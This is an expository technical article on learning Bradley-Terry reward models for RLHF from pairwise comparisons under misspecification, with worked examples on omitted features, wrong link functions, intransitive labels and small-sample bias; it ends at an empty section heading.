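# Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons when the true reward is outside the model class

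## What is being fitted, and the ways the model can be wrong

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response, usually text that a language model has produced in answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model, treating higher-scoring responses as better. They learn the function from comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, rather than writing it by hand. People find comparing responses much easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring responses on a consistent scale. Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

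To turn comparisons into scores, developers nearly always use a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who set it out in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strengths. Most of the theory behind the model assumes that one of the reward functions the developer considers generated the labels. Often none of them did, but the fitting procedure still returns a reward function, and someone has to judge how useful that function is.

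### Comparisons, rewards and the likelihood

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a comparison record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but no score or reason, so we can't tell from it whether the labeller cared about the right name or liked the careful tone.

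The developer next chooses a reward class, the set of reward functions the fitting procedure can choose from. In a common linear class, a pretrained language model converts each prompt-response pair into a list of numbers, the features φ (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum θᵀφ with learned weights θ. Many developers also train the whole network. The class is then larger and harder to describe, but it is still restricted.

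The Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to labels. It assumes that response A beats response B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability p that A wins is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.731 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.881 when it is higher by 2. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward gap. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) is the reward in the class that gives the observed comparisons the highest probability. It maximizes the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. For a linear class, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

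Two responses are enough to see the estimator at work. Suppose 100 labellers compare A with B and 73 of them choose A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is

73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d),

and its derivative is 73 − 100σ(d). Setting this to zero gives σ(d) = 0.73, so d = log(73/27), or about 0.99. The estimator has picked the gap that reproduces the observed frequency. Had all 100 labellers chosen A, the derivative would be positive at every d and the likelihood would have no finite maximum.

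The calculation determines only d, because only the difference between rewards enters the likelihood. Rewards of 1 and 0.01 fit these labels exactly as well as rewards of 1,000 and 999.01. With many prompts, adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt changes no preference probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its method on it. Scores for responses to different prompts therefore can't be compared using comparison data alone. Analysts usually pick one set of rewards by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero or by giving one response a reward of zero. The scale of the rewards does matter under the Bradley-Terry model, where doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

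Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the true order from best to worst is B, A, C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B beats A with probability 0.731, A beats C with probability 0.731, and B beats C with probability 0.881. These numbers come from Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* starts with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and subtracts 1 from each, which doesn't change the probabilities because they depend only on differences between rewards.

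### What the theory promises when the model is right

If the class contains the reward that generated the labels, the situation is called realizable, and maximum likelihood behaves well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a precise version for linear rewards. Let x stand for the feature difference between the two responses in a comparison, let n be the number of comparisons and d now the number of features, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the data. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ and the true parameter θ* satisfy

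‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here C is a constant, B bounds the size of the parameter, and L bounds the size of the features. The number γ is 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)). It becomes tiny when rewards can be large, because labels on pairs with very different rewards nearly always favor the same item and so carry little information about the size of the difference.

Leaving λ aside, the square of the norm on the left is the average squared error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. So the result guarantees that the fitted reward gets the gaps right on the kinds of pairs that labellers actually compared, with an error that halves each time the data quadruples. It guarantees essentially nothing for a direction in feature space that no comparison covers. Zhu and colleagues show that, even with a perfectly specified model, there are problems in which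 a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward therefore falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, however large n is. They fix this by penalizing responses that the data cover poorly.

Using θ* to denote the true parameter assumes realizability. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in the known features, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for it. If the label is coded as 1 or 0 according to which response won, a comparison contributes (label − σ(θᵀx)) · x to the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ. At θ*, σ(θ*ᵀx) is the true probability, so the contribution averages to zero for every pair separately, whichever pairs the developer chose. Without realizability, no parameter makes the average contribution zero for every pair. At best, the errors on some pairs cancel the errors on others, and the value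 of θ at which they cancel depends on the comparison distribution, that is, on how often each pair goes to labellers.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters produces the true preference probabilities. A Bradley-Terry reward model can be misspecified because the function that maps reward differences to probabilities has the wrong shape, because the labels do not follow any reward function, or because the class of reward functions is too small. A bigger network fixes only the last of these problems, and more data does not fix any of them.

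### The wrong curve, and labels without noise

The link is the function that converts a reward gap into a probability. Nothing about human judgement requires it to be σ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, writes the probability as Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ may be any cumulative distribution function, roughly any curve that rises from 0 to 1. This can describe a labeller who perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. The distribution of the noise then determines Φ. Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, and Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's older model.

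The easiest example is a careless labeller who flips a coin one time in five and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of preferring one item to another is then 0.1 + 0.8σ(gap). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a curve of this form for language models that decline to choose and announce that they are picking at random. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, B beats A 68.5% of the time, A beats C equally often, and B beats C 80.5% of the time. In log-odds these are 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. A Bradley-Terry reward needs the two small gaps to add up to the large one, but they add up to 1.55, so no three rewards can reproduce these probabilities.

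The distortion in this example is mild. If the class allows any three rewards and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are in the right order, but the gaps between them are about 0.74 instead of 1. Simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) show a similar pattern. When the noise was standard normal, the Bradley-Terry estimate of one item's score had a bias above 0.16, while an estimator that does not assume a noise distribution had almost none. The coefficients on the covariates were unbiased even under the wrong model. But the sizes of the gaps matter when reward is traded off against something else, and Kallus is concerned that biased rewards lead to a misaligned policy. The mild result also depends on the class being flexible enough to represent the right order.

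The most extreme link is a step function, where the labeller always picks the response with the higher reward, however small the gap. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, distinguish deterministic labels, which are the sign of the reward gap, from stochastic, or noisy, labels, which are +1 with probability σ(gap) and −1 otherwise. Noisy labels reveal the size of a gap through their frequencies, as in the calculation with 73 labellers. Deterministic labels reveal only the order, so rewards of 1, 2 and 0 produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 50 and 0. Telling which kind a dataset holds requires repeated labels on the same pair, preferably from the same labeller, because a crowd of perfectly consistent people who disagree with one another also produces frequencies between 0 and 1.

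When labels are deterministic, the logistic objective is no longer the likelihood of the process that generated them. Jourdan and colleagues study responses sampled from the distribution being estimated, and their estimator adds the logistic preference term to the likelihood of those samples. It converges to the true parameter under standard regularity conditions when labels are noisy, but those conditions are not enough when labels are deterministic. Jourdan and colleagues therefore also require the expected gradient of the preference term to be zero at the true parameter, which they verify for Gaussian and Laplace distributions when the reward is the log-probability of a response.

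Labels from language models, which now replace human labels in many pipelines, are hard to place on either side of this distinction. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) proposes treating them as noiseless, on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry assumptions were originally meant to describe human choice. That is a reasonable point about the model's origin, but a noiseless labeller that follows a reward must at least be transitive, and there is good evidence that language models often are not.

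### When no reward explains the labels

If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scalar reward can reproduce those preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Such cycles are the clearest case in which scalar rewards fail altogether, but the Bradley-Terry model also rules out many preference patterns that contain no cycles.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record drawn from the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. A Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if there is a positive function h such that

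P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that labellers compare. In words, the odds that y beats y′ must factor into a strength for y divided by a strength for y′. The proof takes two lines. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, a Bradley-Terry reward r gives odds of e^(r(y) − r(y′)), so h = e^r works. In the other direction, given h, take r = log h.

If A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, their strengths are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. The odds that B beats C are 7.39, which equals the odds that B beats A (2.72) times the odds that A beats C (2.72). With the careless labeller, the odds that B beats A and that A beats C are both 2.17, which multiply to 4.72. The odds that B beats C are only 4.12, so the condition fails.

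Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the same requirement in terms of loops, or closed paths of comparisons. The log-odds must sum to zero around every loop. This is a strong assumption, since Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities among n responses but only n − 1 free rewards. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 rewards. A sparse dataset can nevertheless meet the requirement simply because it contains no loops. If labellers compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some Bradley-Terry reward fits whatever they answer.

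Pukdee and colleagues show that the condition can also follow from how the data were generated. If, for each prompt, winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions p₊ and p₋, then a Bradley-Terry reward exists and equals log(p₊/p₋). A developer who takes good responses from one generator and bad ones from another satisfies this independence assumption, while one who makes each winner by editing the loser probably violates it. Even when the assumption holds, the reward describes how the developer assembled the pairs, which may or may not be what anyone means by quality, and it may lie outside the chosen model class.

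The careless labeller fails the factorization condition even though every label that is not a coin flip comes from a true reward. Failing the condition therefore rules out scalar rewards only in combination with σ. Strong stochastic transitivity is a test that covers every increasing link at once. It requires that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, each at least half the time, then X beats Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The careless labeller passes this test, since 80.5% exceeds 68.5%.

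In an example of Xing's, no reward fits the comparisons under any increasing link. X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 88% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time. The majorities form no cycle, since they all agree with the order X, Y, Z. But a reward that puts X above Y makes the gap from X to Z wider than the gap from Y to Z, so X should beat Z at least 88% of the time. The labeller in the example has true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in mind but pays unequal attention, because the flaw in Z is obvious next to Y and hard to spot next to X. Labels can fail to fit any reward in this way even when the labeller would endorse one on reflection.

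Such failures appear in real data, to varying degrees. Xing examined 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model rather than against scores in general, because a wrong link function also leaves a cyclic remainder and the votes pool many prompts and voters.

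Chawla and colleagues tested the stronger claim. They asked seven open-weight language models to choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks, varying the wording and presenting each pair in both orders. They then measured how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with what a single noisy ordering could generate. They rejected the single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task, and the intransitivity remained when they held the wording and the order of presentation fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, strongly, the old woman rather than the athlete. The tasks also included comparing the populations of US cities, where one might expect less intransitivity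 than in moral dilemmas because a correct order exists.

### When the class is too small

The remaining fault is that the developer's model class may not contain the true reward, even if labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly for that reward. The usual cause is a missing feature. For example, labellers may care about accuracy when the features measure only length and tone. A network that is too small has the same effect.

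Return to A, B and C with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and suppose that the class has a single feature. It might be length relative to a typical answer, with A one unit longer than typical, B one unit shorter, and C exactly typical. The only rewards available are then

(r(A), r(B), r(C)) = (θ, −θ, 0)

for some number θ. Gopalan and colleagues arrive at this class from another direction. They study direct preference optimization, or DPO, which fits a language model's policy straight to comparisons without a separate reward model. A policy with one adjustable parameter stands for a reward of just this form, approximately, so long as it stays close to its starting point.

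The true reward ranks B first, A second and C third, with A halfway between the other two. Every reward in the class puts C halfway between A and B, so the order is A, C, B when θ > 0 and B, C, A when θ < 0, and all three tie when θ = 0. No θ gives the true order, because ranking B above A requires a negative θ and ranking A above C requires a positive one.

Each pair taken alone presents no difficulty, because some θ reproduces its probability exactly. It is a different θ each time.

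| Comparison | True gap | True probability | Gap in the class | θ that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.731 | −2θ | −1/2 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.731 | θ | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.881 | −θ | −2 |

Adding an indicator for C as a second feature would let the model represent the true reward up to an added constant, with θ = −1/2 and a weight of −3/2 on the new feature. Without that feature, the estimator must fit all three comparisons with a single θ, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

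## Working out what the estimator converges to

Each batch of labels gives a slightly different likelihood, and so a slightly different estimate. As labels accumulate, the average log-likelihood per comparison approaches its expected value, and the MLE approaches the reward in the class that maximizes this expectation. We can therefore find the estimator's limit by studying the expectation instead of a particular dataset. The convention is to minimize the negative log-likelihood, which for a single comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

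### The expected loss

Take one pair, A and B. Let p be the true probability that a labeller chooses A, and let q = σ(r(A) − r(B)) be the probability under some candidate reward r. The labeller chooses A with probability p, which costs −log q, and B with probability 1 − p, which costs −log(1 − q). The expected loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Now add and subtract p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) and collect the terms:

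[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The left bracket is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the label is. It doesn't contain r, so the choice of reward doesn't affect it. The right bracket is the KL divergence from p to q, which measures how far the fitted probability is from the true one. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

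A dataset contains many pairs. Let w be the comparison distribution, so that w(A, B) is the share of all comparisons that go to the pair A, B. Averaging over pairs gives

expected loss = constant + Σ w(pair) · KL(true probability ‖ fitted probability).

Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any distribution of comparisons. Real records list a winner and a loser, so their proof groups the records in which A beat B with those in which B beat A. The group's size gives w, and the share A won gives p. Gopalan and colleagues obtain the same formula for DPO, with raw comparison counts as the weights.

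The estimator converges to the reward that minimizes the weighted average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and its own. The parameter of that reward is the best-fit parameter, which statisticians also call pseudo-true or least false. If the class contains a reward with the right probabilities, the divergence can reach zero and the best fit matches the true probabilities on every pair that labellers see. If not, some divergence remains, and the weights w partly determine which pairs it falls on.

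The same argument applies to parametric models in general, not only to models of comparisons. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the general result using the same add-and-subtract step and the law of large numbers. The result requires the KL divergence to have a unique minimum, along with some regularity conditions. Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) sets out these conditions. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later book by White on misspecification, notes that some forms of it prevent even this modest kind of convergence.

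For linear rewards, the conditions are easy to check. The loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum is global. If every pair has a true probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, there is a unique, finite best-fit parameter. With a neural network, many settings of the weights give the same reward, and training may stop at a poor local minimum. The theorem therefore describes the best fit, which a single training run may not reach.

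The KL divergence doesn't measure whether the fitted reward ranks pairs correctly. Suppose the true probability that response A is preferred to response B is 0.731. Fitted probabilities of 0.99 and 0.47 both miss it by about 0.26, but the divergence is 0.66 for the first, which correctly ranks A ahead, and only 0.14 for the second, which ranks B ahead. When the model class forces a choice between such errors, minimizing the KL divergence can therefore favor a mildly wrong ranking over a correct but overconfident one.

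### What more data changes

More data brings the estimate closer to the best fit but does not change the best fit. Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items and a two-layer network as the reward model. In one condition, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model for a known reward r*. In the other, the researchers altered the preference probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them but r* remained the best fit.

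| Comparisons | Error in the reward, Bradley-Terry labels | Error in the reward, altered labels | Error in the probabilities, Bradley-Terry labels | Error in the probabilities, altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors are root-mean-square distances from r*, and the probability errors are mean absolute errors over pairs. The estimated reward approached r* at roughly the same pace in both conditions. The predicted probabilities improved much less with the altered labels, which did not fit the model. With those labels, the probability error was still falling slowly at the largest sample size, so its limit is somewhat below 0.066.

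In this experiment the best fit is also the reward one would want, because Pukdee and colleagues designed it that way. A class that is too small offers no such assurance. For that case they split the error in a fitted gap by adding and subtracting the gap under the best-fit reward:

(fitted gap − true gap) = (fitted gap − best-fit gap) + (best-fit gap − true gap).

The last bracket does not depend on the sample size. The other bracket, their bound on the squared estimation error, has a part that shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and a misfit term that does not shrink. The misfit term comes from a step that has to cover classes of any shape. For a linear class, the first-order condition, which comes next, makes this term vanish, so the estimator approaches the best fit as n grows.

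### The condition that the best fit satisfies

With a linear reward, one comparison contributes x(y − σ(θᵀx)) to the gradient of the log-likelihood, where x is again the feature difference and y is the label, 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. This follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t) and the derivative of log(1 − σ(t)) is −σ(t). At the best-fit parameter the contributions average to zero:

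E[x(y − σ(θᵀx))] = 0.

The average is over both the pairs that labellers see and the labels they give. Because the loss is convex, any θ that solves the equation is a minimum. Yoneoka, Henmi and colleagues (2015) use this condition in *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates* to define what a logistic regression converges to when it leaves out relevant variables.

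A small rearrangement makes the condition easier to interpret. The quantity 2y − 1 is +1 when the first response wins and −1 when it loses, so x(2y − 1) is always the winner's features minus the loser's. Doubling the condition and moving terms across gives

E[x(2y − 1)] = E[x(2σ(θᵀx) − 1)].

The left side is the average difference in features between winners and losers. The right side is what that average would be if the fitted model had generated the labels. So if one feature is word count, and winners in the data are on average 12 words longer than losers, winners would also be 12 words longer on average if the fitted model labeled the same pairs.

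The condition guarantees only that one average per feature matches. The fitted reward can still give the wrong win rate for any particular pair, or even rank the pair in the wrong order. If labellers like long answers to coding questions and short answers to casual ones, a model with a single length feature matches the overall average and can be wrong about both kinds of question. The model also doesn't match a tendency to choose whichever response appears first, because a feature that is the same for both responses cancels out of x.

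A reward model trained end to end satisfies the same condition for the features in its last layer if training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. But the network also learns those features, so training can change which averages have to match. Adding a penalty on large weights, as many developers do, leaves a gap between the two averages that is proportional to the weights.

### Solving the three-response example

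In the example with responses A, B and C, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the class contains only rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0). If all three pairs are equally common, the feature differences are −2 for B against A, 1 for A against C, and −1 for B against C. The first-order condition is

−2(0.731 − σ(−2θ)) + (0.731 − σ(θ)) − (0.881 − σ(−θ)) = 0.

Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), this simplifies to

σ(θ) + σ(2θ) = 0.694.

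The left side increases with θ, so the only solution is θ ≈ −0.426. The fitted rewards are −0.43 for A, 0.43 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | True gap | Fitted gap | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.731 | 0.701 |
| A over C | 1 | −0.43 | 0.731 | 0.395 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.43 | 0.881 | 0.605 |

The fitted model correctly ranks B first but wrongly ranks C above A. Labellers prefer A to C 73% of the time, but the model predicts 40%. Collecting more labels on these pairs would not correct the reversal, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

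The reversal comes from how the three pairs contribute to the sum in the first-order condition. At θ = 0, where the model predicts 50% for every pair, B against A contributes −0.462, B against C contributes −0.381, and A against C contributes +0.231. The first two push θ negative and the third pushes it positive. The error on B against A is doubled because the responses differ in length by two units. At the solution, the error on A against C (0.336) balances the error on B against C (0.276) plus twice the error on B against A (0.030). Different comparison counts would shift this balance and change θ.

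The average loss at the solution is 0.651 per comparison. Predicting 0.5 for every comparison would give a loss of 0.693, and predicting the true probabilities would give 0.510, which is the entropy term that no reward can reduce. The best fit therefore achieves less than a quarter of the reduction in loss that a reward could achieve. On comparisons of A against C alone, its loss is 0.814, which is worse than predicting 0.5.

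According to Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted reward keeps a pair in the right order whenever its error in the gap between their rewards is smaller than the true gap. Pairs that are close in true reward are therefore most at risk of reversal. The fit gets the gap between B and C wrong by 1.57, but their order is preserved because their true gap is 2. The error for A and C is smaller, at 1.43, but it exceeds their true gap of 1, so their order isn't guaranteed.

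### When the missing feature is correlated with an included one

Medical statisticians have studied missing features for decades, because a logistic regression on patient data nearly always leaves something out. Let u be the difference between two responses in a feature that the model includes, with true weight α, and let z be their difference in a feature that it omits, with true weight β. The true probability is σ(αu + βz). Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive an approximation for what the fitted weight converges to. For one included and one omitted feature it is

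fitted weight ≈ (α + δβ) / √(1 + 0.346 β²s²).

Here δ is the slope from regressing z on u, that is, the average change in z per unit of u. s² is the variance of z that u does not predict.

To derive this, we first write z as δu plus leftover noise, which Matthews and Badi take to be normal with variance s². The true gap is then (α + δβ)u plus normal noise. Next, we replace the logistic curve σ(t) with the very similar normal curve Φ(0.588t), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging this curve over the noise gives another normal curve, with its slope reduced by exactly the square-root factor (0.346 is 0.588 squared). Converting back to the logistic curve gives a Bradley-Terry model in u alone, with the weight above.

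When the two features are correlated, the numerator contains δβ, so the included weight absorbs part of the missing feature's effect. Suppose that labellers give accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, that both differences have unit variance, and that their correlation is 0.5. A model that includes length but not accuracy has a fitted length weight of about 0.5/√(1 + 0.346 × 0.75), or 0.45. This weight is right for predicting labels on similar pairs, because longer answers are more accurate on average. But it misrepresents what labellers value, and it becomes harmful when someone trains a policy on the reward, since the policy can add words without adding accuracy.

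Absorption can also reverse the sign of a weight. If these labellers mildly dislike length, with a weight of −0.3 when accuracy is equal, the fitted weight is still about +0.18. The model then ranks the longer of two equally accurate answers higher, although the labellers prefer the shorter one.

A good fit does not guarantee that the weights are correct. If the included features completely determine the missing one, s² is zero and the denominator is 1. The fitted model then reproduces every preference probability in the data, although its weights differ from the labellers'. Checks on similar pairs cannot reveal the problem, which appears only on new responses where the features are related differently.

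### When the missing feature is independent

If the omitted feature is independent of the included ones, δ is zero and the included weights absorb none of its effect. They would then be unbiased in a linear regression, but in a logistic regression they still shrink towards zero, because the denominator exceeds 1 whenever the omitted feature varies and has a nonzero weight. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) summarizes a similar result from a 1998 analysis by Neuhaus, in which the bias grows with the variance and weight of the omitted variable and disappears if either is zero.

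The cause is that σ flattens at its ends. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates this with a treatment that always raises the log-odds of an outcome by 1, and an omitted patient characteristic that takes two values equally often. The same arithmetic applies to responses. Suppose A is always one unit longer than B, which is worth 1 in reward, and accuracy favors A by 2 in half of the pairs and B by 2 in the other half. A wins 95.3% of the time when accuracy favors it and 26.9% of the time otherwise, for an average of 61.1%. The log-odds of 61.1% are 0.45, so a model that sees only length gives it a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. Accuracy already strongly favors one response in these pairs, so one unit of length changes the win probability less than it would if the responses were equally accurate.

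The amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the omitted contribution to the reward gap and, less obviously, on its distribution.

| Standard deviation of the omitted contribution | Fitted weight when the true weight is 1, normal contribution (approximate) | Fitted weight when the true weight is 1, two-valued contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

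Matthews and Badi tested the formula by fitting models to simulated samples of two million. With one omitted feature of weight 2, correlated at 0.5 with a feature in the model, a treatment effect of 0.5 shrank to 0.347, where the formula predicted 0.350. With two omitted features and only the treatment in the model, it shrank to 0.206, where the formula predicted 0.220. When they replaced the normal variables with heavy-tailed or skewed ones, strong omitted effects caused less shrinkage than predicted. In the two-valued case in the table, the shrinkage was greater than predicted. The formula therefore gives a good estimate of the rough size of the effect, but it is not reliable to the second decimal place when only the variance of the omitted features is known.

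They also give an example of realistic size, using a Mayo Clinic trial of a liver-disease drug. Treating a model with five baseline measurements as the truth, they calculated that leaving out all five would shrink the estimated treatment effect to about three quarters of its correct value. Putting back one of them, the patient's bilirubin level, would reduce the error to about 7%, so adding one strong feature to a small model class can remove most of the error.

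In the independent case, the formula divides every included weight by the same number, which changes the scale of the reward but preserves the ratios between weights. Two responses therefore keep their true order if they are equal in the omitted feature, but may not if they differ in it, because the learned reward doesn't account for one being more accurate. The common factor depends on the normal approximation. With other distributions, the included weights may shrink by somewhat different factors, which could change the order of responses with similar rewards.

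The three-response example shows both effects. Its true reward has a weight of −1/2 on length and −3/2 on an indicator for C. With equal counts, the differences in length and in the indicator are exactly uncorrelated across the three pairs, so the length weight absorbs none of the indicator's effect. The variance of the indicator difference is 2/3, and the formula predicts a length weight of −0.5/√(1 + 0.346 × 2.25 × 2/3), or −0.41. This is close to the exact value of −0.43, even though the indicator is far from normal and, while uncorrelated with length, is not independent of it. The fitted length weight therefore has the right sign and is nearly the right size. The model ranks A below C because it leaves out the −3/2 weight on the indicator for C.

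Shrunken weights are suitable for predicting labels. In the earlier example, A does have a 61.1% chance of winning given only the length difference. The weights cause problems when someone reads them as the strength of labellers' preferences or compares them across models. Two teams with identical labellers can estimate different weights for the same feature because one team also included accuracy, or because accuracy varies more among that team's responses. Yoneoka and colleagues had the same problem when combining models of stroke risk that used different sets of variables. They included the omitted-variable bias in the model that pools the weights, so that a single fit both corrects and combines them. The scale of the weights also matters when a developer trades reward against a penalty for departing from the original policy. Multiplying all rewards by 0.65 has the same effect as making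 that penalty about 1.5 times as strong.

### Small-sample bias in a correct model

The bias discussed so far remains even with unlimited data. Maximum likelihood is also biased in small samples, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) studies the case where each of d items has its own score and labellers compare each pair k times. The true scores lie between −B and B, and the optimizer searches only within those bounds.

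Some bound is necessary, because an item that wins all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score. For example, if B beats C with probability 0.881 and labellers compare them ten times, B wins all ten in 28% of datasets.

But a bound at exactly B introduces a bias of its own. If an item's true score is B, random variation in the labels sometimes lowers its estimate but cannot raise it above B, so the estimate is too low on average. In a simulation with 25 items spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair, Wang and colleagues found that the estimator scored the best items too low and the worst items too high. They prove that the largest bias on any item can be at least a constant times 1/√(dk).

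They let the optimizer search a wider range, from −A to A for some A greater than B. Removing the bound altogether would bias scores upwards for items that win more than half the time. The log-odds curve bends upwards for these items, so a lucky run of wins raises the score by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. With a moderately wider range, this upward bias roughly offsets the downward bias from the remaining clipping. The worst-case bias then falls to order 1/(dk), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the mean squared error stays at the best achievable order, 1/k. In their simulations with true scores up to 1, a bound of 2 worked well. Since B is unknown in practice, they advise setting the bound generously.

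Widening the bounds or collecting more labels does not fix misspecification. In the three-response example, the best-fit value of −0.43 is far from either bound, so widening the bounds leaves it unchanged. Collecting ten times as many labels doesn't change it either. Misspecification can still look like clipping, because clipping and an independent missing feature both pull scores towards the middle.

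Small samples can also exaggerate scores. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with one by Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès, who found that logistic regression without bounds overestimates large weights when there are many features relative to the number of observations. A linear reward on 4,096 features, fitted without a penalty to 20,000 comparisons, is closer to that situation than to 25 items in a round-robin. Overfitting could inflate its weights while a missing feature shrinks them.

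Refitting on a quarter of the comparisons, then half, then all of them can help identify which problem is present. If the estimate keeps drifting in one direction as the sample grows, it probably still contains small-sample bias. Once it stops moving, it has reached the best fit, which may not be close to the truth.

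## Choosing which pairs to compare

The best-fit reward minimizes the average loss over the pairs that labellers see. If the reward class does not contain the true reward, a developer can therefore change the best fit by sending labellers different pairs, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

### When the model is right

If the class contains the true reward, that reward has zero KL divergence on every pair, so it minimizes the average under any comparison distribution. The distribution still affects precision. Suppose we give the three-response example the feature it lacked, the indicator for C, and collect 2,200 comparisons. If we split them evenly among the three pairs, the fitted gaps between B and A and between A and C each have a standard error of about 0.07. If we instead use 2,000 to compare A with C and 100 for each of the other pairs, the standard error for A and C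 falls to 0.05, while the one for B and A rises to 0.18. Both estimates still center on the true gap of 1.

In this situation ordinary maximum likelihood is hard to beat. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, consider a model that a developer fits to data from one distribution, the source, and uses on another, the target. With n observations, the MLE's loss on the target exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

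Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how sharply data from each would determine the parameters. The inverse of I_S describes the variance of the estimate, and I_T describes how much an error in each direction costs on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so reweighting the data has little to offer.

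The result holds only with enough coverage, which here means that I_S is invertible. If labellers compare only A with C, I_S is not invertible, because the data don't determine B's reward in the two-feature class.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. This argument is less convincing for reward models than for most other models, because flexibility doesn't help with intransitive labels or a wrong link function.

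### When the model is wrong

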